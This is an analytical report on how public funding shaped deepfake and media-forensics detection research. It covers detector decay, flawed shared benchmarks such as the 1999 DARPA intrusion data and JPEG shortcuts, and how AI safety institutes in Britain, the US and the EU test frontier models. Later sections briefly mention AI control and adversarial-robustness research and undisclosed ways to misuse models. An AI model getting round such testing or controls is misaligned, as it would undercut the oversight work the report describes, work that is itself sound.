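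Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of fakes from the generators it was trained on and 30 percent of all others. If the generators it was trained on make 90 percent of the fakes in circulation, it catches 84 percent overall. Two years later they may make only 20 percent, and the same detector then catches 42 percent. If one file in ten is fake and the detector still wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine files, the share of its alarms that are correct also falls, from 65 to 48 percent.

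Real detectors can decline faster. The Alan Turing Institute's detectors performed worse on deepfakes that were only six months newer, and the gap between WeVerify and vera.ai was longer than six months.

Retraining can restore much of the loss, but somebody has to collect fakes from the new generator, train the detector on them and check that it doesn't flag more genuine pictures than before. A maintainer who only keeps the software running does none of this. Methods that don't rely on examples of fakes avoid this problem, though changes in cameras can weaken them too, as happened with the sensor-noise fingerprint.

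### Datasets, people and companies

The programs' lasting results may be the datasets, the trained people and the companies those people start, in which case it would be a mistake to judge the programs by their detectors. Deutsche Welle stresses that vera.ai was a research project and that its partners never meant to turn everything into a finished product.

There is a strong case that the datasets outlasted the funding. NIST's list of datasets from MediFor's research teams includes four million unedited photographs from more than 4,000 devices, collected at Dartmouth, and 184 provenance graphs from Reddit that link 10,421 images. It also includes FaceForensics++, which has 1,000 genuine videos and 4,000 altered ones. Trapeznikov and colleagues still begin their 2026 account of the field's benchmarks with FaceForensics++.

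Collections of fakes go out of date much as detectors do, while genuine photographs remain useful as examples of real images whatever generators come next. Trapeznikov and colleagues argue that fixed public datasets cannot keep pace with new generators, and that researchers may tune their detectors to those datasets. They released no data during their own challenge for that reason, but researchers cannot train detectors on withheld files.

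There is also good evidence that the funding developed people's skills, since groups with years of public funding won both SAFE challenges. Deutsche Welle credits the EU projects with a "huge and very positive impact" on its team, which passes what it learns to the broadcaster's fact-checkers. That is a beneficiary's view, but the skills it describes remain useful when a new generator appears, and someone who has built one detector can build the next if their time is funded.

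Spin-off companies are harder to credit to the programs. The best-known example is GetReal Security, a deepfake detection company that Hany Farid co-founded. DARPA paid for some of Farid's research, but so did other agencies and companies over two decades, and GetReal might well exist without DARPA's share. Unlike a research team at the end of its grant, such a company has customers whose fees can pay for retraining.

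## How program design shaped what researchers worked on

Researchers who depend on a program for money have a reason to work on whatever its sponsor measures. Showing that the program changed their work is much harder, because journals, rivals and their own interests also influence what they work on. Here, an effect is documented if participants describe it or an experiment isolates it, plausible if the incentive fits the behavior but something else could explain it, and untested if nobody has checked.

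### The origin of the common test

NIST's yearly MediFor evaluations followed a method that DARPA had used in speech and language research since the 1980s. *Fred Jelinek* (2010), the linguist Mark Liberman's obituary of a speech recognition pioneer, traces the method to a loss of trust. In 1966 a committee led by John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later, Pierce published a letter accusing speech recognition researchers of attracting money through glamour and deceit. He wrote that they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from them.

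Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM, which began work on speech in 1972, ran competing algorithms on the same training and test material and had a program calculate the scores. In 1986 Charles Wayne adopted the idea for a new DARPA program and turned it into a contest between research groups. Liberman thinks DARPA mainly wanted to reassure skeptics at first. Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten.

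In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho describes this "common task framework" as consisting of a public set of training data with the right answers, a group of competitors, and a referee who scores their programs on data they have never seen. DARPA hired NIST as referee for machine translation, and later for MediFor.

The case for a common test is strong. If two teams use their own test material, as forensics researchers did in the 2000s, the better score may come from the easier material. A team that chooses its own examples can also deceive itself. Frequent automatic scoring lets researchers quickly see whether a change helped, a benefit that *More than Marketing?* (2024) credits to DARPA's speech tests. According to Liberman, the method also made it easier for newcomers to enter the field, and the steady gains helped DARPA justify decades of funding before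 any product was a great success. Many small improvements eventually made speech recognition and machine translation usable.

Donoho goes further and argues that machine learning has succeeded essentially in the fields that applied this framework systematically. It is plausible, but not documented, that the framework caused the success. Tasks with clear right answers are easier to score and probably also easier for a machine to learn, and computers and data sets grew enormously over the same period.

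### What the common test rewarded

A common test favors work that raises the score soon over ideas that need years of development before they score well. The best direct evidence comes from language research. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. Senior researchers remembered "patient money" from DARPA that came without required results. One described the agency's attitude under Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001, as "show me the metrics".

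Some of those interviewed regretted the change and thought it had held back neural networks, which did poorly in evaluations until about 2011. Others said that measurement had helped the field abandon elegant methods that didn't work. Their accounts show that metrics changed what DARPA paid for, but they disagree about whether the field gained. Their memories can't show how large the effect was, particularly since the interviewers found some participants through the recommendations of others.

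Sponsors have also used tests to draw researchers to a subject. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), NIST spent more than $6.5 million between 1993 and 1998 on FERET, a face recognition challenge, because the Defense Department wanted more research on the technology. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) attributes the spread of shared tests through AI research to DARPA's authority and resources.

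MediFor's teams plausibly concentrated on raising their scores on NIST's tests at the expense of other work. Mayachitra probably trained its best 2020 detector on the program's earlier test data, but training on all the available data is normal practice, so this does not show that the team neglected other work.

A common test also needs right answers, which were hard to supply for SemaFor's third task, characterization. In *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), an interview with the Washington think tank CSIS, Matt Turek called malicious purpose "super difficult to define" and probably the program's hardest problem. Researchers made some progress on a classification of malicious uses. DARPA paid for this work even though it was hard to measure, so a sponsor that uses common tests can still support tasks that are hard to test that way.

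### The intrusion detection tests of 1998 and 1999

A common test can also mislead a whole field if the shared data is poor. Intrusion detection systems watch a computer network for signs of an attack. Like media forensics tools, they must find rare bad items among many harmless ones. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested systems that DARPA had funded. Real network traffic contains private messages, so the laboratory generated artificial traffic meant to resemble that of an Air Force base and inserted attacks into it.

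John McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) criticized the tests in detail. His most serious objection was that the laboratory had published no evidence that its artificial harmless traffic would set off as many false alarms as real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of odd but innocent data, such as damaged packets (the small units in which networks send data), and McHugh found nothing in the public record to show that the laboratory had considered including it.

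The volume of traffic was also suspiciously low. On four days that McHugh sampled, it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, for a base with "hundreds" of workstations. A university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. This mattered because the laboratory reported false alarms per day, and a detector with the same error rate will raise ten times as many on ten times the traffic.

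DARPA's numerical goal was also ambiguous. It wanted a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent but did not specify what unit to count. Some systems classified single packets, while others classified whole sessions, which consist of many packets. On a network with 10,000 harmless sessions of 100 packets each, a 0.1 percent rate would mean 10 false alarms for a system that classifies sessions and 1,000 for one that classifies packets.

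McHugh could not say whether the flaws had affected the results, but a later experiment showed that they could affect them badly. For *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) wrote a detector that they said "could not possibly work". It looked at one byte, a number from 0 to 255, in each packet that opened a connection to the base. It recorded which values occurred in training and raised an alarm at any new value in the test. They ran it on the 1999 data and then mixed in real traffic from a university server.

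| Byte examined | Attacks caught, of 177 | False alarms | Attacks caught with real traffic added | False alarms with real traffic added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Source address, fourth byte | 71 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Time to live | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Packet size, low byte | 15 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The best version of the detector caught 45 percent of the attacks. The top four systems in the official 1999 test had caught between 40 and 55 percent, with a limit of 100 false alarms. The detector worked because the artificial training traffic came from only 29 outside addresses, so almost any new address belonged to an attacker. The real university server had received connections from 24,924 addresses. Another real network would have given somewhat different numbers, but no useful system can treat every new visitor to a public website as an attacker.

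Mahoney and Chan found that several of their own earlier detectors had caught attacks by relying on quirks of DARPA's data. One used "time to live", a counter that drops by one at each router. Its value was one lower in attack packets than in harmless ones, probably because the laboratory had generated the two on different machines. No one has tested whether the official competitors' detectors also relied on such quirks.

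The evaluations also affected how researchers spent their time. McHugh reports that several researchers credited the tests and the shared data with much of their progress. Others estimated that a third to a half of their effort had gone into evaluation work that gave them little or no benefit. McHugh thought the most useful part was an exercise added in 1999, in which teams had to explain their missed attacks and false alarms. Teams could not learn what to fix from a single score, which he says DARPA wanted.

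### Shortcuts in forensic data sets

Forensic detectors have learned similar shortcuts, usually from compression. The forged and genuine pictures in CASIA v2 were compressed differently, and the same problem probably explains some of MediFor's results on fakes processed by social networks. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found it in all six data sets of AI-generated images they examined. The genuine pictures were mostly JPEGs, while the generated ones were PNGs, a format that preserves every pixel exactly.

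The researchers tested whether detectors exploited the difference using GenImage, a large collection with images from eight generators. When they compressed its fakes, detectors trained on the collection began to accept them as genuine. But compression might have caused this by destroying the generators' traces, so they then compressed genuine photographs, which contain no such traces. A detector trained on images from Midjourney turned out to have partly learned to recognize JPEG files. It correctly accepted 80 percent of the genuine photographs before compression, 95 percent after very light compression and 100 percent after heavy compression.

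Detectors could also use image size as a shortcut. Each generator made square pictures of a fixed size, while the photographs varied in size. Detectors made more mistakes on photographs that were close in size to the fakes they had trained on. After Grommelt and colleagues removed the differences in compression and size, average accuracy on unfamiliar generators rose by more than 11 percentage points for two common kinds of detector. The flawed data had made the detectors worse and exaggerated how well they recognized generated images.

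A biased data set can mislead researchers even if the detector never trained on it. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that heavy compression seemed to improve one training-free detector on GenImage. Correcting for the data set's file-format bias changed this trend but left the large differences between generators intact. The bias therefore distorts conclusions about compression more than those about which generators are hard to detect.

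Researchers were still finding this problem in their own tests in 2026. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test set in which the genuine pictures all had one JPEG compression table and the generated ones another, so a program could separate them from the file headers alone. One detector had an AUC of 0.996, and the researchers could not determine how much of that score came from compression. A simple precaution is to give both classes the same format, and *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) includes a comparison in which neither class has been compressed.

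These experiments show that detectors learn the quirks of shared data, but not that DARPA's or the EU's rules caused this, since GenImage was not one of the programs' tests. The most likely explanation is convenience, because photographs on the web are usually JPEG files and researchers can save a generator's output in any format. However, a shared test spreads the problem, because every team that trains on its data can learn the same shortcut, and comparing the teams' scores won't reveal it.

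### Permission to decline files

NIST let MediFor's teams decline files and reported a separate score on the files they accepted. This rewards specialization, because a team can score well on that measure with a detector that handles only a few kinds of file.

Lincoln Laboratory used a similar rule in the 1999 intrusion test, ranking systems by the share of attacks they caught among those they were designed to catch, according to Mahoney and Chan. When teams explained their errors, many missed attacks turned out to be ones they had deliberately left uncovered, because they had been told to concentrate on algorithms and techniques rather than complete coverage. McHugh thought such gaps were easy to fill and suggested rescoring the systems as if the teams had filled them. His account documents how the instructions affected the teams' work, but not whether the scoring rule did.

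In forensics, teams did enter narrow detectors, such as the one from Kitware that declined most of the fakes from social media. No one has tested whether permission to decline encouraged such detectors. Many forensic methods cannot work on every file, and DARPA paid other MediFor teams to combine specialized detectors, so it would have received them under almost any scoring rule. To isolate the rule's effect, NIST would have had to compare what similar teams built with and without the option.

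For SemaFor, by contrast, DARPA told applicants that strong detection proposals would cover text, images, audio and video. A group that was good only at audio therefore had a reason to join a larger team, which plausibly favored large organizations that could manage many subcontractors. But MediFor's detection teams had also been large, even without this rule.

### Paid suppliers of new fakes

Paying separate teams to supply new kinds of fakes gives detection researchers a reason to prepare for generators they have never seen. McHugh recommended something similar in 2000. Intrusion researchers complained that making their own attacks took a lot of effort, and he proposed an "attack on demand" service that would track and share the latest ones.

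A supplier determined which question at least one published paper investigated. NVIDIA, one of SemaFor's suppliers, ran a contest in detecting images from its newly released generator StyleGAN3. *Detecting GAN-generated Images by Orthogonal Training of Multiple CNNs* (2022) describes a detector trained on about 200,000 fakes from five other generators and tested on the contest's data, where all the fakes came from StyleGAN3.

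No one has tested whether the suppliers changed the direction of the field. StyleGAN3 was available to the public, so researchers could have studied it without a contest. Facebook's privately funded Deepfake Detection Challenge had already used unfamiliar fakes. SemaFor's suppliers may mainly have made the work happen sooner, because a company that makes a generator can prepare test images before anyone else has seen the generator.

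Suppliers can also introduce quirks, as Lincoln Laboratory did with its attack packets. In NVIDIA's contest, the organizers left the images from two of the three collections uncompressed, and they compressed or resized only a few of the fakes from the third. A team could do well on such images without preparing for the way social networks compress and resize pictures. DARPA had several suppliers, which makes it less likely that all the fakes would share a quirk, though nobody appears to have tested this.

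### Fixed terms and phase targets

"Everyone is on a clock at DARPA," Turek told CSIS, and this time limit forces staff turnover. Media forensics had three managers in under a decade. David Doermann started building MediFor in 2015, Turek took it over in 2018 and designed SemaFor, and Wil Corvey took over SemaFor in 2022.

Fixed-term contracts suit invention because an inventor can show by a set date that a new method works, and the sponsor can then judge it. If the method fails, the contract ends and the sponsor can fund another idea. Maintenance has no such end point. A year of good maintenance may only mean that a detector catches as many fakes as it did the year before, which looks like no progress.

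Phase targets also favor performance at the evaluation over performance afterward. Suppose the final target is to catch 90 percent of fakes. One team's detector catches 90 percent at the final evaluation but only 50 percent two years later. Another team makes its detector easier to update, and it catches 85 percent at the evaluation and 75 percent two years later. Only the first detector meets the target, although the second is more useful, averaging 80 percent over the two years compared with 70 percent for the first if both decline steadily.

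DARPA told SemaFor applicants to explain how they would maintain and update their programs' knowledge as forgery changed, but none of the phase targets measured this. DARPA also set no targets for processing time or computing power, although it expected future users to care about computing requirements.

These targets plausibly led teams to neglect upkeep, but Turek's remarks show only that DARPA saw a problem with maintenance. He said that the most efficient way to get technology into the Defense Department was sometimes through a company, because a company with paying customers avoids the usual difficulty of finding government money for maintenance. DARPA had also passed MediFor's algorithms to the department's Joint AI Center, but for assessment and demonstration rather than regular use.

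There are two other explanations for the lack of upkeep. University researchers gain little from maintaining software, whoever funds them. Also, no program followed SemaFor, which may have mattered more for the upkeep of detectors than the length of its contracts. A sponsor can renew its support after a fixed term ends, as DARPA did in speech and language research, where it ran one program after another for decades. That field also gained a lasting home for its data, the Linguistic Data Consortium, which was founded in 1992 because poor access to data was holding back research, according to Cieri, Liberman and colleagues in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*.

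### Deliverables agreed in advance

Partners in the EU's projects agreed on their deliverables before the work began. This arrangement rewards them for finishing what they promised, in a form a project officer can check. It also gives them a reason to keep a component that turns out to work badly, since dropping it might look like a failure to deliver.

vera.ai offers some support for this. Its target for new components ignored their accuracy, and the partners put Fraunhofer's speech detector into Truly Media despite AFP's doubts. It is plausible that the target encouraged this. But none of the partners gave that as the reason, and Fraunhofer would have wanted journalists to try its detector anyway.

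Other evidence suggests that the target had little influence. The partners kept adding components after meeting it and did work that was not in the proposal, such as rebuilding their social network tool. AFP's caution about false alarms suggests that concern for its reputation could outweigh any wish to show more output. The general claim that setting deliverables in advance makes consortia less adaptable remains untested. Researchers could test it by comparing what many consortia promised, what they delivered and what their users adopted.

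DARPA's early language grants show that researchers can work without having to promise results. But the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed remembered a small community where everybody knew each other and could judge work informally. The Commission chooses among consortia from many countries and has to account for public money, so it would find it harder to rely on that kind of trust.

### What journals and companies would have rewarded

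Publishing gave university researchers many of the same incentives. According to Barni and colleagues, forensics and security researchers had their own journal by 2006 and their own workshop by 2009, years before MediFor. Language researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues said that a better benchmark score was the only kind of result reviewers accepted without further justification. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites Koch and Peterson's argument that small improvements to proven methods are a researcher's safest choice under such conditions. Liberman notes that speech and language researchers now use common tests even where no funder requires them.

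Publishing can keep a bad test in use, as happened with DARPA's intrusion data. Organizers of a 1999 data-mining contest, the KDD Cup, based their data set on DARPA's 1998 traffic. Brugger (2007), in *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful*, reports that security researchers went on using such data after McHugh's critique for lack of anything better. After Mahoney and Chan's experiment, many told him they would reject a paper that relied on DARPA's data alone, but data-mining researchers still published results based on it. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, described the 1999 data as widely used despite its known flaws. Reviewers' standards and the shortage of alternatives are the better explanation for this continued use. DARPA's scoring rules cannot explain it, because its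 evaluations had ended long before.

Private funding would have rewarded some of the same behavior, since companies also run common tests, such as Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge and Netflix's $1 million contest for better film recommendations. A company that sells a detector also has an incentive to update it, because customers may leave if it misses new fakes or raises too many false alarms. It has less reason to share training data or publish its failures. These effects are plausible, but the public programs provide little evidence of what companies would have done in their place.

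Sponsors could gather such evidence by testing commercial products alongside the research they fund. Lincoln Laboratory instead compared DARPA's intrusion detection systems with a simple program it described as typical of commercial products. McHugh found that this program was much less sophisticated than the government and commercial systems the laboratory cited as its models. He recommended that an independent party continually test real products by the same criteria as the research systems, because the results would be out of date within months.

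## How AI safety institutes are organized, compared with the forensics programs

For AI models, governments have set up something close to the independent tester that McHugh recommended. Britain, the United States and the EU each have a public body that can examine models companies already sell or are about to release, and none of the three has an end date. These bodies differ greatly in what they can do when a company refuses to cooperate.

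### Britain's AI Security Institute

Bloomberg calls the British institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Its predecessor, a government task force, began with £100 million in 2023. HM Treasury promises another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without stating over how many years. Even spread over four years, that would add £30 million a year to existing funding, more than DARPA requested for MediFor in any year.

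The institute had over 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 models, and had access agreements with the major developers, according to the last annual report of the science department that ran it until July 2026 (DSIT, 2026). But no law entitles the institute to see a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on developers' goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give the institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd's reply stressed its commitment to "rigorous, scientific research", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

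The institute is permanent only in that it has no closing date. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganization takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. The institute's leadership also changes quickly, whereas DARPA's forensics managers stayed longer. Beaumont had joined as director a few months before writing *Our 2025 year in review* (2025), and by September 2026 Henry de Zoete had the job.

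The AI Security Institute publishes only part of its work. This includes a report on trends in frontier AI, research papers, and comparisons such as one, featured on its website, of the hacking abilities of open and closed models. It also gives away Inspect, its testing software, which several other national institutes use. The institute reports individual weaknesses in a model to the developer. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that it had found a large number of them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There are good reasons to keep a working method of misusing a model secret, but the public then can't check how serious the weaknesses were.

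### The American center

The American body is now on its third name. NIST (2025) introduced it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and that abbreviation is still common. Its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier documents had "AI". The new term did not narrow the center's subject to future technology.

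CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to be industry's main contact in the US government, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. So its staff test products they are also supposed to help succeed abroad. Aptima was in a similar position when it moved from evaluating SemaFor's detectors to finding buyers for them.

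Figures on the center's size are poor. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki page, gives an initial budget of $10 million, less than MediFor's in any full year, but this is a poor guide to what the center spends now. According to the same page, the center has no direct regulatory authority, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in August 2024. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* lists six technical teams in April 2026, including ones for cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, and the security of AI agents.

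CAISI publishes guidance, such as a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks. NIST is taking comments on the draft until February 2027. CAISI also publishes assessments of named models, recently DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, all from China. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI didn't need permission to test them or publish the results. For a closed American model, it needs the developer's agreement. This difference in access could easily make CAISI's public record more detailed on foreign models than on the American ones that most Americans use.

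### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which created it in 2024 and pays for it from EU funds. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff. That year the office also sought contractors, for about €9 million, to help it assess dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. It works more like DARPA than the British institute does, because it buys part of its expertise from outside.

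Unlike the British and American bodies, the office can rely on a law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk. It can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

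A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €40 billion, the limit would be €1.2 billion. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained these powers on August 2, 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will use them. A developer can avoid the Act's demands by keeping a model off the EU market, but it would lose European customers. The office's main publications have been guidelines and a code of practice for developers.

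### The network's money for synthetic content

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, but the network has no testing powers of its own. It has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science."

At the launch, the network announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as fraud, impersonation and sexual images made without consent. This was the most direct link between the institutes and media forensics, but the total combined separate pledges. South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia pledged 2.2 million Australian dollars a year through its national science agency. The United States offered $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, USAID, though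 part of that money was for training and the use of AI in partner countries. Private funders pledged most of the rest.

The network had a shared research agenda on the subject, but each funder controlled its own money. Without a common test like MediFor's, it is hard to trace what the pledges produced. The American pledge of $3.8 million was the least secure, because the Trump administration closed USAID in July 2025, less than eight months after the announcement. It is unclear how much of the money had reached researchers by then. NIST's work on detecting synthetic content continued separately in its GenAI program.

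### Part by part

| | DARPA's forensics programs | vera.ai | UK institute and CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long does it last? | About four years each | Three years | No end date, but governments can reorganize them | No end date, with tasks set by law |
| Who chooses the tests? | DARPA and its evaluators | AFP, largely from files under investigation | The institute, within its agreement with the developer | The developer for routine tests, the Commission for its own |
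| Can the tested party see them? | Not in held-out tests | Yes, AFP reported failures to the developers | Possibly, if the model stays on the developer's servers | Possibly, for the same reason |
| Does the tester need consent? | Only once, in the contract | Only once, on joining the project | Yes, unless the model is public | No, for models on the EU market |
| Who must act on a bad result? | Nobody, though DARPA could stop paying | AFP could refuse to release a detector | Nobody | The developer, if the Commission requires it |

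The older forensics programs had more leverage over the teams they tested than the institutes have over AI developers. DARPA paid its teams, so a team that refused an evaluation would have risked its contract. The British institute and CAISI don't pay developers for access and have no comparable leverage. A company that dislikes their results can release the model anyway and decline to submit the next one.

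AI safety institutes also have a harder time keeping their tests secret. In the forensics programs' held-out tests, developers handed over their software to be tested. To test a closed AI model, an institute usually has to send its questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them unless the agreement or the technical setup prevents it. An institute that downloads a public model avoids this problem because it can run everything on its own machines.

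The institutes have an advantage over the forensics programs because they last longer. When SemaFor ended, the people who knew how to test its detectors had to find another sponsor. The British institute can apply what it learns from testing one model to the next, and it can maintain Inspect without waiting for a new grant.

### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026, the British institute lost early access to the newest American models. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share them with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to Politico reporting that Stan summarizes. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" and that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. By then Anthropic had withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists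 Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on September 22, among the models affected.

The administration withdrew the request in October, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the same as the time between Politico's report on September 24 and the Telegraph's on October 11. Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before Politico's report, so the institute probably waited longer than that for that model.

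The request fit with events earlier in the year. In July, two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which organizations could use the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that the administration did not approve releases. Whatever the exact arrangement, the administration had become a third party between tester and developer. Nothing comparable happened in the forensics programs, where the sponsor's own government wanted the tests.

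### The case for and against voluntary access

Supporters of the voluntary approach can argue that it is faster. The British institute had tested more than 30 models by spring 2026, while the Commission's power to demand access was not due to begin until that August. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister tells the House of Lords that developers respect the institute and "that is why it has early access". Developers also benefit because the institute's specialists find weaknesses before criminals do. A willing company may also answer questions and share unfinished versions of its models, while one under a legal order may hand over only what the order requires. These benefits are plausible, but the only direct evidence for them is the number of models tested and statements by people with an interest in the arrangement.

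OpenMFC shows how a voluntary test can fail when teams have little to gain from entering. AI developers have more to gain from being tested by the institutes, but that could change if they come to see testing as a delay or an embarrassment.

The objection to voluntary access is that it makes the tester dependent on the developer. An institute that expects to need a developer's next model has a reason to soften its report on the current one. There is no public evidence that the British institute has done so. In November 2026 it wrote to Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The government published the letter within a day. This public warning is only weak evidence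 that dependence has not silenced the institute, since a warning about the whole field loses less goodwill than a damaging report on one company's product.

Other parts of the British government also benefit from good relations with developers. The October package that gave the institute £120 million included a separate biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The companies may give the government more in credits than it is adding to the budget of the institute that tests them. A minister would now have more to lose in a dispute with them, though that doesn't prove any influence over the tests.

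In a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds objected that the institute's testing before release did not stop Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualized images. She asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. The minister replied that some of those images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. The example is weak evidence about access, because even a perfect test could not have stopped the release. It is better evidence that nobody in Britain has a duty to act on test results before a model goes on sale.

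A legal right of access would stop a developer from refusing for its own reasons, but in September the obstacle was the American government. If British law required early testing and the American government forbade it, American developers would probably have to delay their British releases. The EU could face the same conflict, although its larger market gives it more bargaining power.

### Research grants

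The institutes also pay for research, as DARPA and the Commission did. The British institute launched a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for 25 grants of the maximum size, which is much smaller than the smallest known SemaFor contract. In July 2025 the institute launched a larger fund, the Alignment Project, with about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, was one of several partners supporting that fund.

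Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise the institute not to become a research funder because that could overstretch its technical staff. The forensics programs give some support to this advice. NIST ran MediFor's tests, which was a large job in itself, and did not also have to manage the research contracts. But an institute that sees the newest models knows which problems researchers should work on, and a separate funder would have to learn this secondhand.

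### AI Forge

In June 2026, DARPA resumed its old role as a research sponsor, this time in AI safety, when it and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a program called AI Forge in "close collaboration" with CAISI. The program's founding report, DARPA (2026), lists three subjects: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping AI systems within limits that people set) and adversarial robustness (making them hard to trick or attack). According to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the program's website has since added a fourth, AI assurance. One question for researchers is whether they can detect a developing failure early enough to act and then establish its cause.

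DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the program by arguing that private industry neglects such problems because they "lack immediate commercial applications". Companies do not ignore the subjects altogether, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all do research on interpretability or control. The argument is more convincing for special military needs, such as a system that must keep working while an enemy tries to mislead it. DARPA hopes to reduce the risk of such research until frontier companies see a reason to invest in it themselves. With SemaFor, DARPA hired a company to find commercial users only after that program had ended.

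AI Forge's procedure differs from DARPA's usual one. According to EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, only American universities could answer the opening request for information, which closed on June 22, and each could submit one response. They then join a forum run by the nonprofit Riverside Research, which sends them each call for proposals. Short proposals lead to a "Pitch Day", according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. The sponsors expect members to share the resulting inventions with one another, preferably as open-source software.

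Granted AI, a company that helps applicants find grants, reports that AI Forge awards are worth $750,000 to $3 million (Griffin, 2026, *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*) and last one year. Kitware's SemaFor contract was worth $11.9 million over about four years, or roughly $3 million a year. The largest AI Forge awards would pay a team at about the same rate for a quarter of the time. SemaFor held an evaluation every eight months. A one-year project on that schedule would have only one evaluation, so the team could not show in a second test that it had learned from the first.

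Short projects have an advantage in a field that changes this fast, because sponsors can drop questions that new models have made obsolete. But the upkeep problem that SemaFor's detectors had would arise sooner, because a university group would have to find money to maintain its software after 12 months.

In August 2026, AI Forge's forum had 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, so it has no record to judge yet. If its sponsors want a common test like MediFor's, CAISI is the obvious candidate to run it. CAISI is part of NIST, which scored MediFor's detectors, and it would be testing university research rather than products whose makers can refuse testing.

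### Auditors hired by the companies

Private firms may soon do some of the kind of testing the institutes do. On December 3, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House's AI task force to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Each company must also form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Further deadlines in January cover standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

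The deadlines add dates to an accord that the companies signed in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which calls the accord "nonbinding", and Faisal reports no penalties for missing a date. The companies had four weeks to find auditors for a kind of work that few firms have done. They can meet the deadline by signing a contract, long before anyone has audited a model.

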